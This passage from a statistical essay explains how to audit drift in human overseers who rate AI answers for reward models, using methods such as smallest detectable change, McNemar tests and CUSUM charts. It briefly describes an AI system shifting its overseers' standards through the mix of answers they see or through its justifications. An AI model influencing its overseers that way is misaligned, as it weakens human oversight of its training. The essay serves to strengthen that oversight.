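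Agreement between overseers is less informative. Among Abdulmumin and colleagues' annotators, it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh (1 is perfect agreement). The drop shows that something changed, but not who changed or in which direction. The later batches also overlapped with deadlines and tests, and different annotators labelled the same tweet further apart in time.

### Simpler rules with practice

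Repeated judgments can also change how many considerations a person takes into account. Keswani and colleagues estimated how much each participant's choices depended on each of the kidney patients' eight features. They divided the 404 participants into four groups by how stable their answers and apparent decision rules were. In two groups, totaling 196 people, choices depended on fewer features as the sessions went on. The trends were weak (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19 with session number), so many of these people may not have come to consider fewer features.

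People in both groups gave relatively stable answers to the repeated pairs, so an auditor who only counts reversals could miss this kind of change. Suppose that in March an overseer considers both how dangerous an answer is and who is asking, but by June she considers only the danger. Most of her verdicts will stay the same, because dangerous answers to suspicious users fail under either rule.

The auditor can detect the change by repeating pairs of cases that differ in one feature, such as the same answer about medication given to a nurse and to someone who has just mentioned suicide. If the overseer's verdicts on the two differed in March but match in June, she has probably stopped considering who is asking. If they differ again when she repeats the pairs after a few days off, tiredness is a more likely cause than a settled change in her views.

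### What annotators learn from annotating

Overseers may also get better at noticing what a case contains. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled AI-generated dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

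On average, annotators kept only 65% of the labels for a technique, though the total number of labels hardly changed (from 1,821 to 1,816). Some of the changes had a clear direction. Annotators used the broad category "liking" 25% less often and the more specific "labeling" 46% more often. They also became more certain (from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale), and experts listed more possible consequences per dialogue (from 2.28 to 3.27). In interviews, annotators said they looked again for hidden intent in statements that had first seemed neutral.

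Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators became more competent. A language model that learned from 30 of the later examples predicted labels in the main set slightly better than one that learned from the earlier versions (0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap). But the same annotators had produced the main set after a session that clarified the task, so the gain may only reflect their later habits. The study also had no group that labelled the 30 dialogues twice without doing the work in between. An auditor should therefore not assume that overseers who change with experience have got worse, or that feeling more certain means they have improved.

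### A changed view, a changed scale or a changed concept

The same change in ratings can mean different things. In 1976, the organisational researchers Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in people's questionnaire answers. In alpha change, the person's view of the matter changes while the scale keeps its meaning. In beta change, the person uses the scale differently. In gamma change, the concept comes to mean something else to them.

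Suppose an overseer rates how harmful three answers are, from 0 to 100, and the developer blocks anything above 50:

| Answer | March | June, changed view of self-harm information | June, lower numbers for everything | June, "harmful" now includes offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for poisoning someone | 80 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Facts about self-harm | 60 | 35 | 45 | 60 |
| Joke about a religious ritual | 40 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

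The answer about self-harm passes in June if the overseer's view has changed, but also if her view hasn't changed and she is only giving lower scores. If she now counts offence as harm, the joke fails even though she finds it no more offensive than before.

Concepts seem especially likely to shift when people have only a label to go by. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each one with a category such as "disruption" or "negotiation", doing this three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly consistent (chance-corrected agreement of 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had devised the categories. Shvets attributes this to the expert reinterpreting the categories. But the study had only one reader, and the labels changed in no consistent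 direction, so the changes could also be ordinary fluctuation.

Prevalence-induced concept change may involve more than a change in how people use words. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that the mix of colours people saw also affected how similar they judged the colours to be when they weren't asked to categorise them.

### Checks that tell the changes apart

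To help the overseer use the scale consistently, the auditor can attach a stored answer to each of several points on it, so that 60 means "about as harmful as this answer". These examples should cover different subjects, because the overseer's view of one subject may change. The auditor can also have her rate some other stored answers without the examples. If those ratings all fall together, she is probably using the scale differently.

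Paired comparisons don't use numbers, so an overseer who merely gives lower numbers will still put the three answers in the same order. In the table, the order changes both when her view of self-harm information changes and when her concept of harm changes. Asking her which answer is more likely to lead to injury can separate these two cases. Her choice may change if she now thinks the self-harm facts are less dangerous, but it should stay the same if she has only started to count offence as harm.

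If she has become more tolerant of everything, though, her ratings will all fall and their order will stay the same, just as they would if she had only started using lower numbers. So the auditor should also ask her whether a stored refusal would have been better than each answer, because a change in how she uses numbers wouldn't affect that choice.

The auditor can test whether a shift lasts beyond the day's work by giving the overseer a random half of the repeat cases before she starts and the rest after she finishes, in both March and June. Suppose she rejects 30% of the cases both before and after work in March. If she rejects 30% before work and 50% after it in June, the day's cases or tiredness probably caused the change. If she rejects 50% at both times in June, the new standard has lasted at least overnight. The cases given before work need the same mix of severity in both months,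 because a different mix could shift her standard.

### Shifts that nobody argued for

Some changes in standards are sensible. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2018), Gilbert gives the example of an emergency-room doctor who tells a patient with a broken arm to wait when the room is full of gunshot victims. On a quiet day, the same patient should be seen sooner. Levari and colleagues contrast such cases with a police officer who starts to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has become rare.

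Whether a stricter overseer is more like the doctor or the police officer depends on her task. If the developer wants her to find the worst answers each month, her standard should move as the system improves. If she applies a fixed policy on what the system may say, her standard should stay the same. If she has learned to notice manipulation that she used to miss, having her judge the March cases again would be better than forcing her back to her March standard, which would throw away what she learned.

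The reward model learns the new standard in all these cases, whether or not anyone meant to change it. The AI system can also cause the change without persuading anyone, because its answers make up the mix of cases the overseer sees. A comparison group that never sees such a mix would keep its old standard, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that the system's arguments had changed the overseers' minds. To separate the effect of the mix from the effect of the arguments, she needs a second comparison group that judges the same proportions of good, borderline and bad answers without the system's justifications.

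## Calculating the smallest change that counts for one overseer

An auditor who has measured how much an overseer's answers vary within a week can calculate how much those answers must change between March and June before chance becomes a poor explanation. This threshold is called the smallest detectable change. The method comes from medicine and psychotherapy, where researchers use it to judge whether a patient's questionnaire score has really changed.

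### The standard error of measurement

For now, the session effect and the single-case fluctuation in the three-part model together count as error. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of this combined error in one answer.

Nobody can observe the error directly, but an auditor can estimate it by asking a group of people the same question twice. The variance of their answers in one round (SD²) is the variance of their dispositions plus the variance of the error. If nobody's disposition changes between rounds and the errors in the two rounds are unrelated, the test-retest correlation *r* equals the share of the variance that comes from dispositions. The rest, 1 − *r*, is error, so

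*standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)*.

A change between two sessions contains an error from each. The variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation of the change is √2 times the standard error of measurement. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, which gives

*smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement*.

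de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, give both formulas.

To put numbers in, take the sacrificial dilemmas that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated after a week. They don't publish the spread of the ratings, but they do publish how often and how far ratings changed. The 49% that changed did so by 1.93 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.28, and the rest changed by zero. If upward and downward changes balance, the standard deviation of the change on one dilemma is

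*√(0.49 × (1.93² + 1.28²)) = 1.62 points*.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a smallest detectable change of about 3.2 points on the seven-point scale. Ratings are whole numbers, so an overseer's rating of a case would have to change by at least 4 points, for example from 2 to 6, to count. This calculation and the later ones with these data use the published figures, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong do not report the results themselves.

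The same figures give a standard error of measurement of 1.15 points (1.62 / √2). With a correlation of 0.66, that means a spread between people of about 2 points.

The threshold ranges from 2.9 to 3.7 points when calculated separately for each dilemma. The surgeon dilemma has a low correlation, probably because people rated it so similarly, but its threshold of 2.9 points is close to the 3.0 points for the dilemma with the highest correlation. The standard error of measurement accounts for the spread of the ratings, so it is a better guide for an auditor than the correlation alone.

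Ratings changed less between the second and third sessions, so the threshold falls to about 2.8 points. Participants may have remembered more of their answers by then, or the less consistent ones may have dropped out. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that the first two sessions show how an overseer will behave in the fifth.

### The reliable change index

Psychotherapists often use the same test in another form. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, wanted to tell whether an individual client had changed, since an average improvement in a treatment group doesn't show which clients got better. Their reliable change index divides the client's change by the standard deviation of the changes that error alone would produce:

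*reliable change index = (second score − first score) / (√2 × standard error of measurement)*.

In their example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a measure with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a test-retest correlation of 0.80. The standard error of measurement is 3.35, so error alone would produce changes with a standard deviation of 4.74. Dividing the 15-point rise by 4.74 gives an index of 3.16. An index beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable change, so the smallest detectable change on this measure is about 9.3 points.

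The two methods therefore lead to the same verdict if they use the same numbers. The index is convenient for comparing changes on different scales, while the smallest detectable change is easier to explain to an overseer because it is in points.

Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, uses the label "indeterminate" for people whose change falls short of the threshold. An auditor should use this label instead of "unchanged", because the test can't show that an overseer's judgments stayed the same. Blampied also notes that some researchers find 1.96 too strict and use 1.645, which raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%. For one sacrificial dilemma, that would lower the threshold from 3.2 to 2.7 points.

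### What the formulas assume

Both methods assume that errors follow a bell curve. The changes on a single dilemma don't, because half of them are exactly zero. A rough check suggests that this causes only limited error. Any change of 4 points or more crosses the middle of the scale, so it must be a reversal. Reversals made up 14% of ratings and averaged 3.56 points. If about half of them were 4 points or more, chance alone would put about 7% of ratings over the threshold instead of 5%. The bell curve fits averages over many cases much better.

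The formulas also assume that error is equally large in both sessions. If it isn't, the auditor can add each session's error variance, as in the general formula in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*. Suppose an overseer's standard error is 1.15 points in March but 1.5 in June, because she is working faster. The threshold for one case then rises to about 3.7 points (1.96 × √(1.15² + 1.5²)).

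More serious errors come from using the wrong kind of reliability. Researchers often replace the test-retest correlation with a measure of internal consistency, such as Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how well a person's answers to different questions agree within one session. This avoids a second session but hides the session effect. If a bad mood makes an overseer harsher on every case, her answers will still agree with each other, and the mood will look like part of her disposition. *A novel way to quantify schizophrenia symptoms in clinical trials* cites research in which effects of this kind inflated reliability estimates from a single occasion by as much as 24%.

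Suppose internal consistency is 0.90 but the test-retest correlation is only 0.66. An auditor who uses 0.90 will set the threshold at 54% of its proper level, and about 29% of overseers who haven't changed will seem to have drifted. In *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023) simulated people who hadn't changed and estimated reliability from internal consistency. With bell-shaped scores and samples of 25 people, the reliable change index flagged 14–30% of them. The researchers expected 5%, but part of the excess comes from their cut-off, because they counted index values beyond 1.65 in either direction, which should flag about 10% even with the right reliability.

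Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues point out that the test-retest correlation depends on the interval between the tests. If the interval is too short, people remember their earlier answers, which makes the threshold too low. Over too long an interval, some people really change, and their changes inflate the estimate of error. An auditor who set the threshold by comparing March with June would therefore count any drift between those months as error and set the threshold too high.

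A threshold is also uncertain because it is estimated from data. *Improving the Reliability of the Reliable Change Index* criticises the usual practice of calculating thresholds from one sample, since another sample would give a different threshold. Even with 288 people, the 95% interval for the average correlation on the sacrificial dilemmas runs from 0.58 to 0.72. That uncertainty alone puts the threshold anywhere between 2.9 and 3.5 points.

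For a single overseer, the auditor can avoid some of these problems by giving her the same 50 cases twice within a week or so and calculating the standard deviation of her 50 changes. This needs no correlation and no data from other people, who may be more or less consistent than she is. With 50 changes, the estimate will typically be off by about 10%. The estimate still leaves out the session effect, because a mood that shifts all 50 answers by the same amount doesn't affect the standard deviation.

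### More cases or more sessions

A threshold of 3.2 points is useless for detecting gradual drift, but an auditor wouldn't rely on one case. Suppose that an overseer rates 50 AI answers in March and again in June, and that her fluctuations on each are as large as those on the sacrificial dilemmas. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the smallest detectable change in her average rating is

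*1.96 × 1.62 / √50 = 0.45 points*.

With 100 cases it would be 0.32. These figures are too optimistic, because they ignore the session effect. Let it have a standard deviation of 0.2 points in each session. This value is an assumption for illustration, since the published data on the dilemmas don't reveal it. The threshold becomes

*1.96 × √(1.62² / 50 + 2 × 0.2²) = 0.71 points*

with 50 cases, and 0.64 with 100. (The 1.62 already includes any session effect in the original data, but removing it changes the result by less than 0.01.) Even with an unlimited number of cases, the threshold would never fall below 0.55.

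Spreading the cases over several days helps more, because the moods of different days also partly cancel. If session effects are independent, the thresholds are:

| Cases in each month | All in one session | Over two sessions | Over four sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Fifty cases over two sessions give the same threshold as 200 cases in one, with a quarter of the work. The overseer still needs to judge each case in both months. The sessions should be far enough apart that the overseer's mood in one doesn't carry over to the other, so two sessions in the same bad week may be little better than one.

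To estimate the session effect, the auditor can look at how much the average answers of several overseers change in the one-week retest. Suppose that these average changes, each over 50 cases, have a standard deviation of 0.36 points. Fluctuations on single cases explain only 0.23 of this (1.62 / √50). The rest comes from session effects, of which each change contains two:

*√((0.36² − 0.23²) / 2) = 0.20 points*.

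This is a simple version of generalizability theory from psychology, which estimates the variation due to cases and occasions separately. *Beyond classical metrics* uses the term "transient error" for the variation specific to one person on one occasion. The estimate is an average over several overseers, so an unusually moody one would need more retests of her own.

### The chance of missing real drift

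Despite its name, the "smallest detectable change" is not a size of drift that an audit will always detect. The threshold applies to the change the auditor observes, which is the real drift plus error. If an overseer has really drifted by exactly 0.71 points, error is as likely to push the observed change below the threshold as above it, so the audit will miss the drift half the time.

Smaller drift is much harder to find. McAleavey (2021), in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, describes the index as "highly insensitive to real changes" and argues that it is the best method in only a few situations. According to a calculation in a 2023 supplement to that paper, the index detects only 17% of real changes that are as large as the standard deviation of changes due to error. In the audit with 50 cases and one session in each month, a change of that size is a drift of 0.36 points.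 The drift would have to be about 1 point (2.8 × 0.36) to have an 80% chance of detection.

When the audit detects small drift, it overestimates the size, because a small change passes the threshold only if error has made it look larger. In the supplement's example, detected changes are on average 2.5 times as large as the real ones. An overseer whose drift of 0.36 points was detected would seem to have drifted by about 0.9. At her next audit she would probably seem to have gone most of the way back, and her supervisor might credit a reminder he gave her in between. The auditor can avoid this mistake by using the first result only to decide whom to retest, and estimating the size of the drift from new sessions.

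### Yes-or-no verdicts

With yes-or-no verdicts, the number of changes shows how consistent an overseer is, but only the direction of those changes is evidence of drift, as in the example of the reworded form. Suppose she changes her verdict on 14 of 100 repeat cases between March and June.

The exact version of McNemar's test looks only at the cases on which the verdict changed. If nothing has shifted, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The auditor calculates how often 14 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For a split of 12 to 2, the probability is

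*2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.013*.

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways in which none, one or two of the 14 changes can go in the rarer direction, and the factor of 2 covers drift towards either side. For an 11 to 3 split, the probability is 0.057, just over the usual limit of 5%. With 14 changes, the auditor therefore needs a split of at least 12 to 2, a net shift of 10% of the repeat cases.

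The required split depends on how many verdicts changed:

| Changed verdicts out of 100 | Least uneven split that counts | Net shift |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 8% |
| 14 | 12 to 2 | 10% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10% |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 12% |

With five or fewer changes, no split is uneven enough to fail the test, since even 5 to 0 has a probability of 6%. A very consistent overseer who judges only easy cases can therefore never fail it.

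With 14 changes, the exact test gives a false alarm only 1.3% of the time, well below the 5% limit, because counting an 11-to-3 split as drift would push the rate above 5%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favours the less cautious mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of exactly the observed split. This lowers the p-value for 11 to 3 from 0.057 to 0.035, so that split would also count, but it raises the false alarm rate with 14 changes to 5.7%. The auditor should choose the version before seeing the verdicts.

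A large number of changes can be informative even when they balance. If the overseer changed 14 verdicts in the one-week retest but 30 between March and June, 15 in each direction, she may have become less consistent. She may also have grown stricter about self-harm and more lenient about insults, so that two real shifts cancel out. The auditor can find out by testing each subject separately, provided they picked the subjects in advance.

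Both versions of the test assume that the changes are independent, so neither allows for session effects, such as a good mood in June that pushes many verdicts towards acceptance together. On the invented 0-to-100 scale with its cut-off at 50, suppose that half of 100 cases have a disposition of 60 and half 40. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 10 points for single-case fluctuations and 3 points for session effects. By rough arithmetic, more than a quarter of audits would then produce a false alarm. With 1,000 cases, about three-quarters would, because a larger sample makes a shift easier to detect but doesn't show whether only her mood caused it.

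An audit can fix this by comparing the net shift with the net shifts in one-week retests. In this example, the retest shifts would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a shift between March and June would have to reach about 22 points to count. As with ratings, adding sessions would lower this threshold much more than adding cases would.

### Overseers audited because of extreme answers

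The calculations so far assume that the March answers didn't influence the auditor's choice of overseer or cases. If a supervisor instead asks for an audit because one overseer's March ratings look alarmingly lenient, that overseer will probably look stricter in June even if their moral judgments haven't changed.

This is regression to the mean. An extreme result usually owes something to a real difference and something to luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat itself. Francis Galton noticed the pattern in families, where very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. According to *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes*, it is bound to occur whenever two measurements correlate imperfectly. If the spread of scores is the same in both sessions, the expected second score is

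*average + r × (first score − average)*.

Suppose that overseers rate how harmful AI answers are from 0 to 100. The team's average is 50, and one overseer's is 30. If the correlation between overseers' averages in the two sessions is 0.66, her expected average in June is

*50 + 0.66 × (30 − 50) = 36.8*.

She will seem to have become nearly 7 points stricter. If her supervisor sent her on a training course in April, people will credit the course. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people can easily mistake regression for the effect of a programme when they have no equivalent comparison group. Conversely, if her June average is still 30, the auditor may wrongly conclude that nothing has changed, when by this calculation she is about 7 points more lenient than expected.

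The auditor should therefore compare her June average with 36.8 instead of 30. If different overseers' averages have a standard deviation of 10 points and her disposition hasn't changed, her June average has a 95% chance of being within about 15 points of 36.8 (1.96 × 10 × √(1 − 0.66²)). Even a June average of 23 would be within that range and so not unusual.

Better measurement makes the correction smaller. If the auditor averages enough cases and sessions to raise the correlation to 0.9, the expected June figure is 32, only 2 points above the overseer's March average. The correction can be wrong if the auditor uses the wrong group's average. An overseer who handles only questions from doctors may be lenient because she is following her guidelines, and her scores should then regress towards the average for colleagues doing the same work, not the whole team's.

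Choosing which cases to repeat by the overseer's earlier verdicts causes a similar problem. Suppose an overseer rejects 50 of 100 cases in March and, through ordinary inconsistency, would change seven verdicts in each direction if she judged them all again. If the auditor repeats only the 50 she rejected, all seven changes will be towards acceptance. McNemar's test gives a 7-to-0 split a p-value of 0.016, so she appears to have grown more lenient when she hasn't changed. The auditor should choose the repeat cases without looking at her March verdicts. If it is too late for that, the auditor can have her judge the chosen cases again straight away and compare her June verdicts with these new ones.

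### Detectable change and important change

An audit may detect changes that don't matter, and some changes that matter may be too small for it to detect. Jacobson and Truax describe an obesity treatment after which patients lose an average of two pounds. This can be a statistically large effect if people's weights otherwise hardly vary, but it is of little use to the patients. Similarly, an auditor with thousands of repeat cases spread over many days could detect a shift too small to change anything the AI system does.

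The smallest important change is the smallest one that would matter for overseeing the system. De Vet and colleagues explain that it cannot be calculated from the spread of scores, because somebody has to decide what counts as important. Medical researchers often ask patients whether they feel better and measure how much the scores changed among those who say yes. The result depends heavily on how much improvement the question asks about. In studies where patients had to feel a little or somewhat better, the smallest important change was about one standard error of measurement. Where they had to feel much better, it was about two and a half times that.

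The smallest change that counts can also depend on direction. De Vet and colleagues cite a study in which cancer patients who felt worse had considerably larger changes in score than those who felt better to a similar degree. An AI developer might likewise tolerate a moderate shift towards strictness but want to know about a small shift towards accepting instructions for self-harm.

A developer could judge how much drift matters by its consequences, since overseers can't report this the way patients can report how they feel. It could shift an existing set of ratings by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 points, train a reward model on each version, and check at which shift the resulting system starts to give answers that its safety policy forbids. If this happened at 0.3 points, that would be a defensible figure for the smallest important change. The experiment would have to reflect how many overseers drift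 together, because one person's ratings may have little influence on a reward model trained on ratings from hundreds of people.

*Minimally important change and smallest detectable change of the OSTRC questionnaire*, a study of injured runners, states that when monitoring people over time, the smallest detectable change should be smaller than the smallest important one. The audit with 50 cases and one session in each month fails this requirement, because its detection threshold is 0.71 points and the important change is 0.3. If the overseer really drifts by 0.3 points, the audit will miss it about 87% of the time.

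Suppose that the audit finds a change of only 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 0.8. The interval includes zero drift, but also drift more than twice as large as the developer can accept, so the result doesn't show that her standards have held steady. Readers could miss this if the report said only "no significant change" and left out the interval.

To bring the threshold down to 0.3 points for this overseer, the auditor would need about eight sessions of 25 cases in March and eight more in June. Even then, the audit would detect a drift of exactly 0.3 only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 16 sessions in each month. Few overseers have that much time, so a developer worried about shifts this small has to combine the answers of several people.

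## Testing a whole team and repeating the audit

A developer can detect smaller shifts by pooling the answers of several overseers. By chance, some overseers will accept more than usual and others will reject more, so much of this variation cancels in the team's average. If all of them have become slightly more lenient, that shift remains in the average.

### An audit of 20 overseers

Suppose that 20 overseers each give yes-or-no verdicts on 50 repeat cases in March and again in June. Suppose also that 14% of verdicts change by chance, as they did for the sacrificial dilemmas. The auditor then has 1,000 pairs of answers and should expect about 140 changes. If nobody's standards have shifted, each change is equally likely to go either way, as in the sign test for one overseer. The difference between the two directions has a standard deviation of √140, or about 12 changes, so

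*smallest detectable net shift = 1.96 × √140 / 1,000 = 2.3 percentage points*.

For one overseer with 50 cases and seven changes, the same formula gives a threshold of 10.4 points. Five overseers would lower it to 4.6 points, and 50 overseers would lower it to 1.5.

Suppose 20 overseers average 4.5 changes towards acceptance and 2.5 towards rejection. A split of 4 to 3 or 5 to 2 would look ordinary for a single overseer. But across the team the split is 90 to 50, a net shift of 4%, which chance would produce in fewer than one audit in 1,000.

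As with a single overseer, the audit will miss half of all drifts that are exactly as large as the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, the drift has to be larger:

*(1.96 + 0.84) × √140 / 1,000 = 3.3 percentage points*.

### Overseers as the independent units

These figures are too optimistic because they treat the 1,000 answers as if they came from 1,000 separate people, when session effects move many of an overseer's verdicts together.

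Suppose that session effects add a standard deviation of 8 percentage points to each overseer's net shift. This is an assumption for illustration. Fluctuations on single cases contribute 5.3 points (√7 / 50), so the threshold for the team becomes

*1.96 × √((5.3² + 8²) / 20) = 4.2 percentage points*,

and a drift needs to reach 6.0 points for an 80% chance of detection. An auditor who still used 2.3 points would raise a false alarm in 28% of audits, not 5%.

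Some overseers are also more consistent than others. Markiewicz and colleagues compared annotators' labels with the same annotators' earlier ones, and agreement averaged 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for the others (1 is perfect agreement). These differences alone don't raise the threshold. If half the team changed 5% of verdicts at random and the other half 23%, there would still be about 140 changes, and those in opposite directions would still tend to cancel out.

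A few overseers with much larger session effects than the rest can raise the team's threshold. Because variances add, one overseer whose session effects have a standard deviation of 24 points contributes as much uncertainty as nine overseers with a standard deviation of 8. In a team with two such overseers and 18 with a standard deviation of only 4 points, the threshold would be 4.4 points, slightly higher than if everyone had a standard deviation of 8.

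The auditor can fix this by calculating one net shift per overseer and testing whether the average of the 20 shifts differs from zero. The standard error, the typical chance error in that average, is the standard deviation of the 20 shifts divided by √20. With so few people, the auditor should also use a multiplier of 2.09 instead of 1.96, which raises the threshold from 4.2 to 4.5 points. The calculations below use 1.96 for simplicity.

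*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* faced the same problem when comparing patients' answers with those of relatives, since each pair of people answered many questions. The ordinary McNemar test would have underestimated the standard error. The study therefore used an adjusted version by Durkalski and colleagues, which treats each pair of people as a unit. If all overseers judge the same number of cases, the adjusted test comes down to

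*χ² = (sum of the overseers' net changes)² / sum of the squared net changes*.

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The earlier split of 90 to 50 is a net change of 40 verdicts. In one possible team, ten overseers each have a net change of 4 towards acceptance, five have 2 towards acceptance and five have 2 towards rejection. The squared changes add up to 200, so χ² is 8.0 (1,600 / 200), which is strong evidence of a common shift. In another team, two overseers each have a net change of 14 towards acceptance, ten have 2 towards acceptance, four have none and four have 2 towards rejection. The total is still 40, but χ² drops to 3.6 (1,600 / 448) and is no longer significant. The ordinary McNemar test gives 11.4 in both cases because it doesn't account for which overseers changed. In the second case, the auditor should look at the two overseers individually before saying anything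 about the team.

People who test AI models have to make the same correction. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks a model each question in six paraphrases, but treats the question as the independent unit because answers to paraphrases of one question tend to agree. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that this correction can more than triple standard errors.

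If all 20 overseers judge the same 50 cases, a few of those cases can also skew the team's result. A news story about one drug, for example, might change everybody's verdict on the three cases that mention it. If each overseer gets her own random selection from a large pool, no single case can have much influence.

### Events and errors that affect everyone

Other influences shift the whole team's judgments on nearly every case. These can include a news story, the season, or a large event like the pandemic that began between the two surveys in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries.

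Suppose that shared events typically move the team's average by 2 percentage points between two audits. This uncertainty doesn't shrink as the team grows, so with any number of overseers the threshold stays above 3.9 points (1.96 × 2). For the team of 20, the different sources of chance add up like this:

| What the auditor allows for | Standard error | Smallest detectable net shift | Drift with an 80% chance of detection |
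|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation on single cases | 1.2 points | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |
| The same, plus each overseer's session effects | 2.1 points | 4.2 points | 6.0 points |
| The same, plus shared events | 2.9 points | 5.7 points | 8.2 points |

Treating overseers as the units deals with the second row but not the third. If bad news makes all 20 overseers stricter by the same amount, their net shifts will be no more spread out than before, so the auditor will calculate a small standard error even though the average is misleading.

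Choosing repeat cases by their first verdicts can also mislead the auditor about the whole team, because regression to the mean then moves everyone's results in the same direction. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) discuss this problem in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Their setting is examination marking, where markers rescore selected old scripts to check whether standards have changed. In one of their constructed examples, the second score is equally likely to be 1 or 2 whatever the first score was. The average seems to fall by 0.4 points if 90 of the 100 selected scripts first got a 2, and to rise by 0.3 if only 20 did.

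An auditor may still want equal numbers of accepted and rejected cases, for example to detect drift in both directions. Donoghue and Sgammato's solution is to analyze the two groups separately. For the cases an overseer first rejected in March, the auditor compares how many she accepts in June with how many she accepted in a retest during March. The auditor then does the same for the cases she first accepted. In their simulations, only this kind of comparison worked properly, and it usually had a good chance of detecting real drift.

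### What a comparison group costs

An auditor can remove the effect of shared events by giving the same cases, in the same months, to people who don't work with the AI system. The estimate of drift is then

*overseers' net shift − comparison group's net shift*.

Suppose both groups became 3 points stricter after a news story, and the overseers also became 5 points more lenient for other reasons. The auditor would see the overseers shift 2 points towards acceptance and the comparison group shift 3 points towards rejection. Subtracting the comparison group's shift from the overseers' recovers the 5-point change. The subtraction also removes seasonal change and the effects of a new form, as long as they affect both groups equally. It doesn't remove influences that reach only the overseers, such as a new policy, a strict new supervisor or a different mix of routine cases.

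Kaplan includes a similar comparison. He fine-tuned some AI models on medical advice that was partly and subtly harmful, and others on correct medical advice. The models trained on harmful advice shifted much more. Since both groups had been fine-tuned, he could attribute the larger shift to the content of the advice.

The comparison group's average also contains chance error, however. If the two groups are the same size and their judgments fluctuate equally, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one group. In the audit of 20 overseers, this raises the standard error from 2.1 to 3.0 points and the threshold from 4.2 to 5.9. Getting the threshold back to 4.2 would take 40 people in each group, or 80 in total, four times the size of the original team.

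For this small team, using a comparison group therefore gives about the same threshold as simply allowing for shared events (5.9 points against 5.7). With 80 overseers and 80 other people, the threshold falls to 3.0 points, compared with 4.4 for 80 overseers alone. But even a small team has a good reason to use a comparison group, because nobody knows in advance how much shared events will shift people's judgments. The 2 points were an assumption, and one major scandal could move the team by 10.

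Overseers may be hard to find, but the comparison group can be larger than the team. If it has 60 people, the threshold for the 20 overseers would be 4.9 points. This figure assumes that the comparison group is as consistent as the overseers, which may not be true of people hired online for ten minutes.

### Twelve tests a year

If the auditor tests for drift every month, chance gets twelve opportunities a year to produce a false alarm. With independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is

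*1 − 0.95¹² = 46%*.

Testing five subjects, such as self-harm and insults, separately each month raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a year to 95%. Separating subjects is still useful, because Kaplan found that the shift after harmful advice was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour and that a single overall score would have missed it.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With twelve tests, each uses a 0.4% significance level, so 2.87 replaces 1.96. For the team of 20 with session effects, this raises the monthly threshold from 4.2 to 6.1 points, and drift must reach about 8 points to have an 80% chance of being detected in a given month. The correction keeps false alarms rare but makes slow drift even harder to detect.

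The twelve tests aren't independent if the auditor compares every month with the same March answers. If the team was unusually strict that March, every later month will look lenient. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then below 46%, but false alarms tend to come in runs, and three in a row can look like convincing evidence of drift. It is therefore worth collecting the starting answers over several weeks.

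### Adding up small monthly changes

Even with a corrected threshold, each monthly test ignores the months before it. Six months of slightly too lenient judgments are stronger evidence of drift than one, even if no single month is remarkable. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, accounts for this by adding up the monthly deviations. E. S. Page described it in 1954, and manufacturers have long used such methods for quality control. According to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, hospitals often use CUSUM to monitor surgeons.

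Suppose that before a new AI system arrives, the team accepts an average of 50% of the hidden repeat cases each month, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The auditor draws each month's cases at random from the same pool so that overseers don't memorize them. She then follows the steps in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control.

She subtracts the usual 50% from each month's figure and divides by 2, which expresses the deviation in standard deviations. Then she updates a running sum:

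*new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this month's deviation − k)*.

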